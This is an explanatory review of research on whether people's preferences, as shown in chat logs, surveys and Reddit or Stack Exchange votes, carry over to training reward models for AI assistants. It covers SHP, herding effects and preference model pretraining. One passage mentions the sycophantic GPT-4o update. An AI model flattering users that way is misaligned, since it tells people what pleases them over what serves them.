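People can also be wrong about why they want help. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting an AI to help them write, but it had almost no relation to their choices. The effort involved predicted their choices best (a correlation of about 0.6). Users ranked effort nearly as high as urgency (2.18 and 2.06 on average), so their main mistake was to greatly overrate urgency. People also don't reliably know when to trust their own descriptions. Ellis and Huang's participants could hand their decisions to an AI agent guided by their written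 instructions or to one guided by their past choices, and many picked the less accurate agent.

### Which machine and which human people have in mind

People judge machines by the ones they know. Clark and colleagues' interviewees knew Siri, PRISM's participants answered in 2023, and Anthropic's participants knew Claude. People may also leave out qualities they take for granted, so a wish they rarely mention may still be strong.

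*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) partly avoided this problem by asking people, after a chat, whether they would prefer an AI that was more or less human-like than the one they had just talked to. This gives everyone a specific machine to think about, but their answers depend on that machine. The same person could ask for more warmth after using a stiff chatbot and less after using a gushing one.

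Some wishes are also easier to admit than others. Clark and colleagues' interviewees did not want a machine as a friend, but several thought one might help people who were isolated, elderly or anxious. They may have been right about themselves, but people also tend to say that something is for others when they would be embarrassed to want it themselves.

Follow-up questions can draw out more than a respectable first answer. Many of Anthropic's participants began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, they said they wanted more time with their families. It's hard to know whether the second answer was more honest or just sounded better.

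"A human" is as vague as "an AI". Shi and colleagues' results suggest that people may be willing to confide in "a human" and still prefer an AI to a stranger. Ibrahim and colleagues instead asked about someone close. A developer can't learn much about forum votes from either comparison, because a forum commenter is usually a stranger whom the reader doesn't plan to meet.

A more useful survey would ask people what they want from a stranger and from an AI assistant helping with the same task. It would also show them actual replies, since people who agree that they want trust or empathy can mean different things by those words.

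## Records of how people use chatbots

Records of chatbot conversations come mostly from people who just want something done, whereas survey and experiment participants know that a researcher is interested in them. The records show how people address a machine and what they ask of it. Both matter for transfer, because a reward model trained on conversations between people will have to score replies to whatever people ask an assistant.

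### Fewer courtesies for a chatbot

Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared messages that customers sent to human service agents with messages sent to chatbots built on language models. They looked at the stage where the customer explains what they need. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, scored each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities.

| Quality of the customer's message | Difference when writing to a human |
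|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | +14.5% |
| Grammar | +5.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | +1.4% |
| Informativeness | −0.5% |
| Clarity | −0.5% |
| Emotional intensity | −0.9% |

The last three differences are not statistically significant. Customers were blunter and a little more careless with the chatbot than with a person, but they told it as much and showed as much emotion. Zhou and colleagues' meta-analysis similarly found that people disclosed about as much to a machine as to a person but were less considerate towards the machine.

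Zhang and Yu suggest that customers think of a chatbot as less socially sensitive. They also describe an earlier study of a chat service staffed partly by people. In that study, users who knew a human was involved wrote longer messages with more complex sentences and mainly cared about the impression they were making.

Using a language model as the judge makes it easy to apply one standard to every message, but its ratings may not match people's views of what is polite. The scale also combined politeness with formality, so a friendly, casual message could score low. Zhang and Yu withheld the messages for privacy reasons and published only relative differences. If messages to chatbots averaged 2.5 for politeness, a gap of 14.5% would be about a third of a point, but we don't know the average or how much the scores varied. Outsiders also can't check whether the two groups of customers had similar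 problems, and some customers may have reached a human only because a chatbot had failed to help them.

Zhang and Yu then tested whether the difference in style makes a model trained on human conversations perform worse. They trained a small language model on 13,000 opening messages to human agents and tested how well it could identify what customers wanted from 1,357 messages to chatbots. They also made two rewritten copies of the training messages, one terse and one more formal than the original. In the terse copy, a polite request for help with a trip became "paris next month. flights hotels?"

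Training on all three versions improved accuracy by 2.9% compared with training on the originals. Training on only the terse copy reduced accuracy by 2.6%, and training on only the formal copy by 1.8%. Zhang and Yu conclude that a model needs to see varied styles.

The terse copy did worst, which is surprising because customers are terser with chatbots. One possible reason is that the rewriting went too far. It lowered the grammar scores by about 16%, roughly three times the real gap between messages to humans and to chatbots. The combined set was also three times as large as the others, so some of its advantage may have come from having more examples. The test measured how well a model understood a request, not which reply the customer would have liked.

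### Matching a partner's words

Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, found much less difference between how people write to machines and to each other. The study used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with ChatGPT and agreed to share. Blevins measured convergence, the tendency to use the kinds of words that one's partner has just used:

convergence = chance that a reply contains a feature when the previous message did − overall chance that a reply contains it

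Suppose 60% of a user's replies contain an article ("a" or "the"), but 63% do when ChatGPT's last message contained one. The user's convergence on articles is then 0.03. Blevins averaged such scores over nine classes of function words, such as articles, pronouns and prepositions, and separately over 100 common nouns. For comparison, Blevins used two sets of conversations between people, one of everyday dialogues and one of technical support chats.

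| Who is replying | Function words | Nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Users, to ChatGPT | 0.035 | 0.141 |
| People, in everyday dialogues | 0.036 | 0.132 |
| People, in technical support chats | 0.020–0.022 | 0.103–0.104 |
| ChatGPT, to users | 0.068 | 0.442 |

On both measures, people adapted to ChatGPT about as much as they adapt to each other. ChatGPT adapted to them far more.

This is compatible with Zhang and Yu's findings, because convergence leaves out a person's general way of writing. A customer might use a personal pronoun in 80% of messages to a human agent but only 50% of messages to a chatbot. If a partner's pronoun raises those chances by three points, to 83% and 53%, convergence is 0.03 with both partners, though the customer is still much terser with the chatbot. Zhang and Yu measured something closer to the gap between 80% and 50%, while Blevins measured the three-point increase.

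Convergence and courtesy may also have different causes. Linguists generally regard convergence as largely unconscious, and Nass and Moon's account of mindlessness predicts that people will carry such habits over to machines. Courtesy depends more on whether the writer thinks anybody could be offended. In 2021, Bhatt and Rios found that people adapted differently to bots than to other people, and attributed the difference to the bots' often incoherent replies. Blevins suggests that people converge out of habit once a machine is fluent enough.

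But the convergence score may make users look more adaptable than they are. ChatGPT copies its users, so someone who often writes "not" will get replies that also contain "not". If the user then carries on as before, the formula counts the match as the user adapting to ChatGPT. Blevins suspects something like this with negation, where users scored 0.081 and people talking to each other scored close to zero. If this also happens with other words, people may adapt to ChatGPT less than to each other.

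WildChat is also an unusual sample. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Bowling with ChatGPT* that nearly 95% of its users have only one conversation in it, and that people may behave differently when they know others will read what they type.

Karnam and colleagues avoided this by asking 300 people to donate their past ChatGPT conversations, which contained about 825,000 exchanges. They used GPT-4o to look for human-like language on both sides. The share of ChatGPT's messages with features such as saying "I" or expressing sympathy rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to about 60% by the end of the records. The share of users' messages that treated ChatGPT like a person stayed between 20% and 30%. Even that count is generous, since most of these messages qualified by calling ChatGPT "you", and under a fifth contained a word such as "please". So although people may match ChatGPT's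 wording from one message to the next, they did not address it more like a person as its language became more human-like.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

The companies that run chatbots hold the largest usage records. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Aaron Chatterji and colleagues had a language model sort users' messages by topic so that no researcher had to read them. According to Zao-Sanders (2025), in *Making Sense of Research on How People Use AI*, 78% of messages asked for practical guidance, writing or information. About 10% asked for tutoring or teaching, which counts as practical guidance, and 4.2% were about coding. Only 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection.

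OpenAI now publishes monthly figures based on the same sorting instructions and a sample of a million messages. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports these shares:

| Type of message | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
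| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that requests for information make up about another fifth of messages. Guidance, writing and information together therefore still account for roughly 70%.

The move away from work began before these latest figures. Chatterji and colleagues found that the share of non-work messages rose from 53% to more than 70% in the year to June 2025. But Rijo (2026) warns in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI has since revised its series, so the old and new percentages aren't exactly comparable.

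People also ask chatbots for practical help outside work, such as how to fix a tap, so a message that isn't about work isn't necessarily personal. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) separates messages that ask for information, messages that ask ChatGPT to do something, and messages that express views or feelings without seeking either. Outside work, asking for information is the largest category, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). At work, people are more than twice as likely to want something done.

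People also ask questions on forums, so forum votes may be a reasonable guide to many of these conversations. They are probably less useful for writing and media, which together make up about 30% of messages. Forum users answer questions about cover letters but seldom rewrite a whole letter, so developers will find fewer votes on full rewrites.

Personal use looks more common among committed users. Karnam and colleagues recruited people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Mental health was the topic of 5.7% of their conversations, behind health (10.1%), finance (9.4%) and roleplay (6.4%). GPT-4o also labelled the role that users gave ChatGPT in each exchange, which was adviser in 47.6%, assistant in 38.1% and companion in 14.2%. These labels agreed with human judgements only 72% of the time.

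How common the companion role appears also depends on whether researchers count people or exchanges. By mid-2025, nearly 70% of participants used ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month, up from about 40% a year earlier. But companionship made up 9.1% of the average participant's exchanges and 14.2% of all exchanges, which suggests that a few heavy users contributed a large share of it.

*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed a WildChat sample in which conversations about relationships and personal reflection averaged 2.96 exchanges, compared with 1.35 for translation and 1.08 for creating an image. If other users behave similarly, personal topics make up a larger share of messages than of conversations.

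OpenAI's figures may miss some private use because they leave out people who have deleted their accounts or have not allowed OpenAI to train on their data. Someone who confides in ChatGPT has more reason than most to do either. The figures also leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so they understate work and programming.

### The ranking that put therapy first

A much-quoted ranking seems to contradict these records. Marc Zao-Sanders's *How People Are Really Using Gen AI in 2025* (2025), written for *Harvard Business Review*, listed the top 100 uses of generative AI. Therapy and companionship came first, followed by organising one's life and finding purpose. The year before, generating ideas came first and therapy and companionship second, according to IP CloseUp's *Harvard Business Review Research Finds the Top Use of Gen A.I* (2025).

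Zao-Sanders read Reddit and Quora posts, along with articles about particular uses, and added each example to a tally. The final ranking reflected perceived usefulness and scale of impact, so it depended on judgements of importance as well as frequency. Therapy and companionship ranked first, but Zao-Sanders later explained that they made up only about 4% of the examples.

Much of the apparent conflict with OpenAI's records comes from how Zao-Sanders divided up the list. A use can rank first with 4% of the total if the rest is spread over a hundred other categories. Therapy and companionship shared one entry, while at least 20 of the top 100 entries were about writing. Merging the writing entries could easily have put writing first.

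Even so, 4% is about twice the 1.9% in ChatGPT's records. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found a similar share in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*. Of the 137,154 posts they analysed from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, 4,815 (about 3.5%) were about therapy, emotional attachment or both.

| Source | What researchers counted | Personal share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT records, 2025 | Messages about relationships or personal reflection | 1.9% |
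| Donated histories | Conversations about mental health | 5.7% |
| Zao-Sanders's 2025 data | Examples of therapy or companionship | about 4% |
| r/ChatGPT, 2022–2025 | Posts about therapy or attachment | 3.5% |
| r/ChatGPT, one week in August 2025 | Complaints about GPT-5 that involved emotional use | at least 30.5% |

These categories differ, so a gap of one or two percentage points is weak evidence of a real difference. The mismatch in categories is less likely to explain the last row, where emotional use featured in at least 406 of 1,332 complaints when OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o. Dai and colleagues take this as evidence of how much such use matters to people, even though it makes up under 2% of messages.

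Dai and colleagues note that earlier research found that novelty and strong feelings often drive social media posts. Someone who loses an AI companion therefore has more reason to post than someone who got a spreadsheet formula to work. Posts about a use can also become rarer as the use becomes routine. Between January 2023 and November 2025, questions about how to use ChatGPT and requests for guidance fell from 61% to 26% of the help requests on r/ChatGPT, while ChatGPT kept gaining users.

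Zao-Sanders defends forum posts as a source, arguing that people using an alias will discuss intimate matters and sometimes report what happened afterwards. That is true, and message logs rarely include what happened afterwards. But even anonymous posters may hold things back. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that people in Reddit communities for AI companions wrote about companionship and romance, and relatively rarely about sexual roleplay. This might reflect what they do in private or only what they will discuss in public, and we can't tell which from the posts alone.

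For the 2026 edition, Zao-Sanders and Sara Biuk analysed a larger set of 12,637 uses and added posts from LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube, as reproduced in bobmorris.biz's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026). Therapy and emotional use again had the most examples, according to Neodata Group's *How People Are Really Using AI in 2026* (2026). Adding posts makes the count more precise but doesn't correct for what people choose to post.

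The mix of topics affects how well forum preferences appear to carry over. Suppose, for illustration, that forum preferences correctly predict which reply an assistant's user prefers 70% of the time on practical matters and 50% of the time on emotional ones. The overall figure is 69.6% if 2% of conversations are emotional, but 64% if 30% are. A developer who estimated the mix from complaints on Reddit would overestimate the emotional share and so underestimate how well the preferences transfer overall.

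A small share can still be a lot of conversations. Zao-Sanders reports that people were sending ChatGPT about 20 billion messages a week in late 2025. If 1.9% of those were about relationships and personal reflection, that would be 380 million a week. A reward model that fails on these messages could do considerable harm even if its average accuracy is high.

### What people type and what they want back

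A developer could not tell from even a complete log which replies to prefer. Someone who types "paris next month. flights hotels?" might want a bare list or a full and friendly answer. People may leave out "please" because they think a machine doesn't need it, and still enjoy courteous replies. ChatGPT's tendency to copy its users would be good if people wanted replies in their own style, but Blevins measured only how much copying there was. An experimenter would have to offer people both matching and non-matching replies to find out whether they like it.

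Karnam and colleagues studied what happened when ChatGPT ended a reply with a question or an offer of further help. Users took up about 43% of these suggestions. The share of conversations in which they did so at least once rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period studied. Accepting an offer is not necessarily a sign of approval, since it may require only one word and someone may accept because the first answer was incomplete.

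Returning to a chatbot doesn't clearly show approval either. People may return out of habit, or because a therapist costs too much. They may also come to want what they have been getting, as Shi and colleagues' 28-day study suggests. Heavy use was part of the evidence that reassured OpenAI before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. People who disliked an assistant enough to leave also disappear from the records. Karnam and colleagues, for example, required 90 days of activity, which excluded anyone who gave up in the first month.

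Changes in use can also follow changes in the product. According to OpenAI's August report, the share of messages involving images and other media grew after the company released a new image generator in April 2026. People may have wanted pictures all along but only then found ChatGPT good enough at making them.

A conversation that ends after one reply is just as ambiguous. The reply may have solved the problem, or the user may have decided that asking again was pointless, and the log looks the same either way.

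## What votes on social platforms measure

A vote on a social platform is a deliberate sign of approval or disapproval, whereas chat logs seldom show whether someone liked a reply. But a comment's score also depends on when it was posted, where it appeared on the page, how many votes it already had and who was reading. If votes are a poor record of what people like from one another, a reward model trained on them will be a poor guide for developers, even if people want exactly the same things from an assistant.

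### How SHP turns scores into preference pairs

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built SHP from 18 question forums on Reddit, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. According to Stanford's dataset card, each forum had at least 100,000 subscribers. They looked for forums where readers valued answers for being helpful and where answers did not rest entirely on personal experience. They then made the pairs in four steps:

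1. They collected each forum's 1,000 top-scoring posts and used Reddit's search to find similar ones, up to 7,500 posts per forum.
2. They kept unedited text posts from before 2023 with a score of at least 10.
3. They took up to 50 comments per post, leaving out any by moderators, deleted users or the person who wrote the post. Each comment needed a score of at least 2. (A comment starts at 1, gains a point for each upvote and loses one for each downvote.)
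4. They compared the comments under a post two at a time. If the later comment had the higher score, they labelled it as preferred.

The last step is meant to account for exposure. An early comment has longer to collect votes, so its higher score may only mean that more people saw it. A later comment that outscores it had less time to collect votes.

Suppose someone asks how to keep a pie crust crisp. A comment posted at noon reaches a score of 40, and one posted at three o'clock reaches 55. SHP labels the later comment as preferred. If the noon comment had reached 55 and the later one 40, SHP would contain no label for the pair, because the noon comment's three extra hours online could explain its lead.

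(The card's selection list states the time condition the other way round, with the preferred comment written "no later than" the other. This looks like a slip. The card's introduction gives the rule as described here, and each pair has a field for how many seconds after the less preferred comment the preferred one appeared, which is never negative.)

Under this rule, the first comment under a post can never be the preferred one in a pair, because there is no earlier comment to compare it with. Even if an experienced baker posts a perfect first answer within five minutes and gets 500 upvotes, SHP never labels that answer as preferred. If people who answer late also tend to write more, a reward model could learn to favour longer answers partly because of timing. This is a guess, but a developer could check it by comparing the lengths of early and late comments with similar scores.

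The forums also contribute very different numbers of pairs. Four of them, on engineering, cooking, baking and changing people's opinions, supply just over half. On the last, r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, so votes there may reward persuasion more than help. According to the card, the preferred comment isn't necessarily the more factual one. The card lists r/AskHistorians as an exception because its moderators expect citations, but that forum supplies less than 1% of the pairs.

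### Votes that follow earlier votes

Reddit users can usually see a comment's score before they vote, and may go along with it. Ordinary voting records can't show how often this happens, because a good comment will attract both early and late votes anyway. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on a news site that worked much like Reddit. They randomly chose some of the 101,281 comments in the study to receive a fake upvote or downvote and left the rest alone.

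A fake upvote on a comment made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote it and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. A fake downvote had little overall effect. MIT News reports that it led to more downvotes, but also to more upvotes from people who seemed to be correcting it.

At least part of the fake votes' effect came from changed opinions rather than a change in who voted. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that the researchers could examine this because they observed the same users many times. They found little evidence that an upvote attracted more generous voters, but the same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes.

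The effect also varied by topic. Upvotes led to more upvotes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about IT, economics, fun or general news. Herding may therefore be weaker on practical questions like those in SHP, though comments on IT news differ from answers to IT questions.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar experiment on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They added a random vote to about two thirds of each group. Four days later, they subtracted their own votes and compared the scores.

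| Random vote | Change in posts' average score | Change in comments' average score |
|---|---|---|
| Upvote | +11.0% | No significant change |
| Downvote | −5.2% | −37.4% |

For comments, this is nearly the opposite of what Muchnik and colleagues found. The difference may come from how the sites order comments. The site in the 2013 experiment put recent comments first, while Reddit's order depends on votes and its pages show only the top 200 comments by default. Glenski and Weninger suggest that in a long thread, a single downvote may be enough to push a comment out of sight. Its score then stays low because few people see it, whatever they would have thought of it. (The averages are also fragile, since most comments got no votes at all and a few got thousands.)

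SHP's creators acknowledge herding and say that independent voting might have produced different labels. Labels are most at risk when the two scores are close. Suppose an early upvote raises a late comment's final score by 25%, from 36 to 45, and an earlier comment has 40. SHP counts the late comment as preferred, but without the early vote the pair would have had no label. In the pie example, the late comment would still have won without a 25% boost, because its score would have been 44 instead of 55. The dataset card suggests that developers consider using only pairs in which one comment has, for example, at least twice the other's score. That would guard against a distortion of this size, but 25% is an average, and some comments may have gained much more.

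Voters can follow signals besides the score. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) analysed votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities and found that voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before. The mark may be evidence that the answer worked, but votes influenced by it partly repeat the asker's judgement. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) cites research in which scores and acceptance marks misled programmers into using insecure code.

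### What voters see before they vote

People also vote on what they can easily see on the page. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recorded everything 309 Reddit users clicked on the site for a year. A user was about four times as likely to interact with the top post on a page as with the tenth. Participants voted on 41,540 posts, 73% of them without opening either the content or the comments.

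The 73% figure doesn't apply directly to SHP, which uses votes on comments. A comment's text is already on the page, so a voter has probably read at least some of it. A comment's position in the thread is a more serious problem, and SHP's time rule can't fully correct for it. If a comment posted three hours late gets a few quick upvotes, it may stay at the top of the thread for the rest of the day and get more readers than the earlier comment it is compared with, despite having been up for less time.

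Burghardt and colleagues found similar habits on Stack Exchange. An answer's place on the page and its share of all the words written in reply to the question both helped predict whether people chose it. Both mattered more when there were more answers, perhaps because people stopped reading them all. Longer answers may also be better, so the link with length doesn't prove that voters were lazy. But quality alone is hard to square with the stronger effect of place and length when there were more answers.

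In *GuessTheKarma*, Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018) tested how much information a Reddit score still contains about people's preferences. Their online game showed players two images from the same forum, with titles but without scores. Players said which image they preferred and guessed which had received more upvotes. About 50 people judged each of the 400 pairs.

In 68% of pairs, most players preferred the image with the higher Reddit score, where chance would give 50%. The figure was nearly 90% when one image had scored in the top 5% of its forum and the other in the bottom half. The researchers concluded that differences among the top quarter of scores meant little. This is a concern for SHP, which draws on each forum's most popular posts and may often compare two comments that both did well.

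Herding and exposure don't explain all of the errors, because people also disagreed with one another. Reddit scores matched the majority's choice about 60% of the time when players were divided and about 75% when they mostly agreed. They matched a single player's preference only 54% of the time. An assistant usually answers one person at a time, and a score that predicts the majority fairly well may still be a weak guide to what that person likes.

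The study used images, and people may agree more about whether an answer is useful than about whether a photograph is beautiful. With written advice, Kumar and colleagues' raters did favour the top-voted comments. Many of the players in the image study also came from a Reddit forum about web games, so their tastes may have differed from those of the original voters. Scores were more accurate in smaller forums, where each post has less competition for attention, but the study covered only eight.

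### Jokes and answers that please a crowd

A vote can reflect a real preference and still be a bad guide to how an assistant should answer. Someone browsing a forum may prefer a good joke to a correct answer, especially if they didn't ask the question.

Developers have run into this problem when choosing training data. For *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on only 1,000 carefully chosen question-and-answer examples, many of them from forums. They could select Stack Exchange answers automatically because most suited a helpful assistant. But they found that highly upvoted Reddit answers "tend to be humorous or trolling" (meant to provoke people), so they selected those by hand.

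They took questions but no answers from r/AskReddit, a large general forum, because its top answers weren't reliable. They used those questions only for testing. The 150 Reddit answers they trained on were stories, poems and similar pieces from r/WritingPrompts, where people write to entertain others.

Even the Stack Exchange answers needed filtering. The LIMA team took the top answer to each selected question if its score was at least 10, then threw out answers that were:

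- shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096;
- written in the first person;
- dependent on other answers, as in "as mentioned above".

The rule against the first person is the most relevant to whether preferences carry over to AI assistants. A reader may upvote "I had this noise in my old Honda, and it was the alternator" because the writer has been through the same thing, but an assistant has no such experience.

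In a separate test, the researchers trained two copies of a smaller model on 2,000 Stack Exchange answers each, but filtered the answers for only one copy. ChatGPT rated that copy's replies about half a point higher on a six-point scale. The test can't show which filter helped, and ChatGPT may prefer replies that sound like an assistant's.

The remark about Reddit was the researchers' own assessment, not a count. *A survey of Community Question Answering* (2017) similarly observes that memes and sarcastic one-liners often get many upvotes without answering the question. Well-moderated forums like those in SHP probably have fewer of these, but jokes can also affect votes on replies that do answer the question. If two people give the same correct advice about a pie crust, the funnier reply may well get more upvotes, in line with Movva and colleagues' finding that Reddit voters favoured jokes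 and informality.

### The people who vote

The person who asked the question is at most one voter among many. SHP leaves out comments by the asker and doesn't record which answer the asker found most useful. If the top answer requires a stand mixer and the asker doesn't own one, the data won't show that the answer didn't help.

Stack Exchange records which answer the asker accepted, but its largest site, Stack Overflow, no longer pins that answer to the top of the list. According to Stack Exchange's announcement, the site now sorts answers by votes unless the reader chooses another order.

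The crowd may not be the worse judge. The asker knows the problem best, but may not know enough about the subject to spot a bad answer. Burghardt and colleagues found that askers seemed to rely more than voters on shortcuts such as an answer's length and position. Still, the asker is the closer match for training an assistant, because an assistant's user, like the asker, has to live with the answer. An onlooker and the person concerned can prefer opposite replies, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts showed.

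Few onlookers vote. About half of the 309 users whose clicks Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger recorded voted in less than 1% of their interactions with the site. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) roughly estimates that only 0.25% of Reddit's daily visitors vote on what they view. People who feel strongly about a comment are more likely to vote, so a score may leave out many readers who found an answer moderately useful but didn't vote. SHP's creators also warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and from Western, English-speaking countries.

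The score also hides disagreement among voters. A comment can reach 55 with 54 upvotes and no downvotes, or with 154 upvotes and 100 downvotes. SHP includes the share of positive votes for each post but only the net score for each comment, so a reward model trained on it would treat these two comments the same. An assistant that gave the second kind of answer would annoy about two in five of those voters.

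### Likes, engagement and what people say they want

On many platforms, software decides what people see before anyone can vote on it. It often ranks posts by engagement, meaning how likely a user is to like, share, reply to or linger over them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested whether ranking by engagement gives people what they say they want.

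In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

People wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the recent ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets also expressed much more anger (by 0.47). Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so extra time was a poor sign that people were seeing what they wanted.

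Asking people what they want has its own problems. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the tweets by participants' answers, the selection became less angry and less partisan. But it became less partisan mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side, and hostility towards that side stayed about as common as before. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to re-rank, so a platform with more to choose from might do better.

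Engagement also combines very different actions. A like is much closer to a forum upvote than an angry reply is. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied these actions separately on X (formerly Twitter) in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They asked users how much they cared about values such as tradition and caring for others, then compared the answers with the values that a language model found in the posts those users engaged with. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect match.

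| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People's likes and reposts matched their stated values to some extent, while their replies hardly did. This is mildly encouraging for training on votes, and a reason not to count replies as approval. But the figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people. Epstein and colleagues also found that a post's total likes and reposts from all users, which are the same kind of total as a forum score, matched a user's values less well than the user's own likes and reposts did.

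### What votes offer that paid ratings don't

Despite all this, votes have real advantages. They cost a developer nothing to produce, and there are a great many of them. SHP has more than four times as many pairs as the 91,000 its dataset card gives for Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, which adds Stack Exchange, has more than a million. (Whether developers may use people's posts this way is a matter of licences and consent.)

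Many voters probably also know the subject. Someone who reads a baking forum every week has baked enough to see that a recipe won't work, while a paid rater with no interest in baking may only notice that it sounds confident. Voters' expertise is hard to verify because they are anonymous, and voting on general forums such as r/AskReddit requires none. But for specialised questions, their likely expertise is a serious reason to prefer forum votes to paid ratings.

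Votes may also reflect preferences that nobody has managed to write down. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts, including answers, stories, jokes and academic papers, for *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. The judgements included community votes, choices by expert judges, and decisions to accept or reject a text, such as an asker accepting an answer. The researchers used software to find criteria that predicted these judgements, such as whether a paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. They then checked how much better a model could predict the judgements by learning directly from them and the texts.

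The written criteria always missed something, even in mathematics, where the gap was 8% to 26%, depending on the task. They missed the most for community votes, and the gap tended to grow with the number of people judging. A developer who replaced votes with a list of rules would lose part of what voters respond to. But that part is hard to inspect. It may be good judgement about whether a proof is elegant, or a shared taste that users of an assistant don't have. Spangher and colleagues tried to remove misleading clues, such as the time of day when someone posted, but they don't claim to have shown that what remains is expertise.

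A large number of votes can make up for occasional mistakes, such as a voter pressing the wrong arrow, but not for the advantage of being at the top of the page, because most voters are looking at the same page.

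## Tests of models trained on platform votes

Votes may teach a reward model something about what people want from an assistant, even if they are an imperfect record of what forum users like. To test this, researchers can train a model on votes, then show it pairs of replies from another setting and measure how often it gives the higher score to the reply people preferred there, compared with 50% for random guessing.

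### Votes as a first stage of training

Askell and colleagues ran early tests of this kind in 2021. A reward model usually starts out as a language model and then learns from a small, expensive set of preference pairs. They added a stage in between, called preference model pretraining, in which the model learned from millions of public comparisons before it saw the small target set. The comparisons came from three places:

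- 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers, ranked by upvotes, with a bonus for an answer the asker had accepted
- 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, ranked by upvotes
- 1.4 million pairs of Wikipedia passages, one containing suspected vandalism and the other showing the text after an editor had removed it

Suppose voters preferred answer A to answer B. The obvious lesson for the model is that A should score higher than B. Askell and colleagues instead put a label in front of each answer and turned the pair into two comparisons:

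1. GOOD:A should score higher than BAD:A.
2. BAD:B should score higher than GOOD:B.

The model no longer compares A with B directly. It learns whether "good" or "bad" is the better label for each answer.

After training on the target sets, models that had started with these good-or-bad comparisons were more accurate than models that had started with the original rankings. The advantage averaged about 5 percentage points with 500 target pairs and 2 points with 5,000. (Both groups had pretraining, so these figures don't show how much pretraining helps compared with none.)

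This surprised some of the researchers. Their explanation is that a model trained on rankings has learned to place every answer on a single scale, and has to unlearn part of that scale if the target set ranks answers differently. A model trained to divide answers roughly into good and bad has less to unlearn.

The explanation was checked with a toy problem in which a model learned one ranking of a list of symbols and then a different ranking of the same symbols. The more the two rankings differed, the more examples the model needed to learn the second. When they differed enough, it learned the second more slowly than a model that had never learned the first. Good-or-bad labels worked about as well as a moderately different ranking.

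The same could happen with forum votes. If a forum ranks replies much as an assistant's users would, the votes are a useful starting point for training. If the two rankings differ enough, a developer would do better without the votes.

Pretraining helped, at least for models with more than about a billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and it helped most when the target set was small. But it worked well only if the model was also trained to predict the text of the better reply, as in ordinary language-model training. Models pretrained on the comparisons alone typically did worse than models with no pretraining. Askell and colleagues suspected that these models had learned trivial clues, such as the length of a reply.

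It's also unclear how much of the benefit came from people's tastes, because pretraining on the Wikipedia passages, which contain no votes, helped too. Some of the benefit may come from training in comparing two texts.

The target sets were very different from conversations with an assistant. One involved choosing the better of two summaries, another involved choosing the most sensible continuation of an event, and five were about ethics, such as whether an action was morally acceptable. One of the ethics sets overlapped with r/AmITheAsshole, so Askell and colleagues left that forum out of the pretraining data.

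In a side experiment that is more relevant to assistants, they replaced the less popular Reddit comment in each pair with text from a language model, so that the model being trained learned to prefer popular human comments to machine-written ones. This worked better than training on the original pairs for event continuations and somewhat better for summaries, but results on ethics were mixed. They suspected that it helped on the first two because those target sets also contained machine-written text. An assistant's replies are all machine-written, so ordinary forum pairs may be poor training data for judging them.

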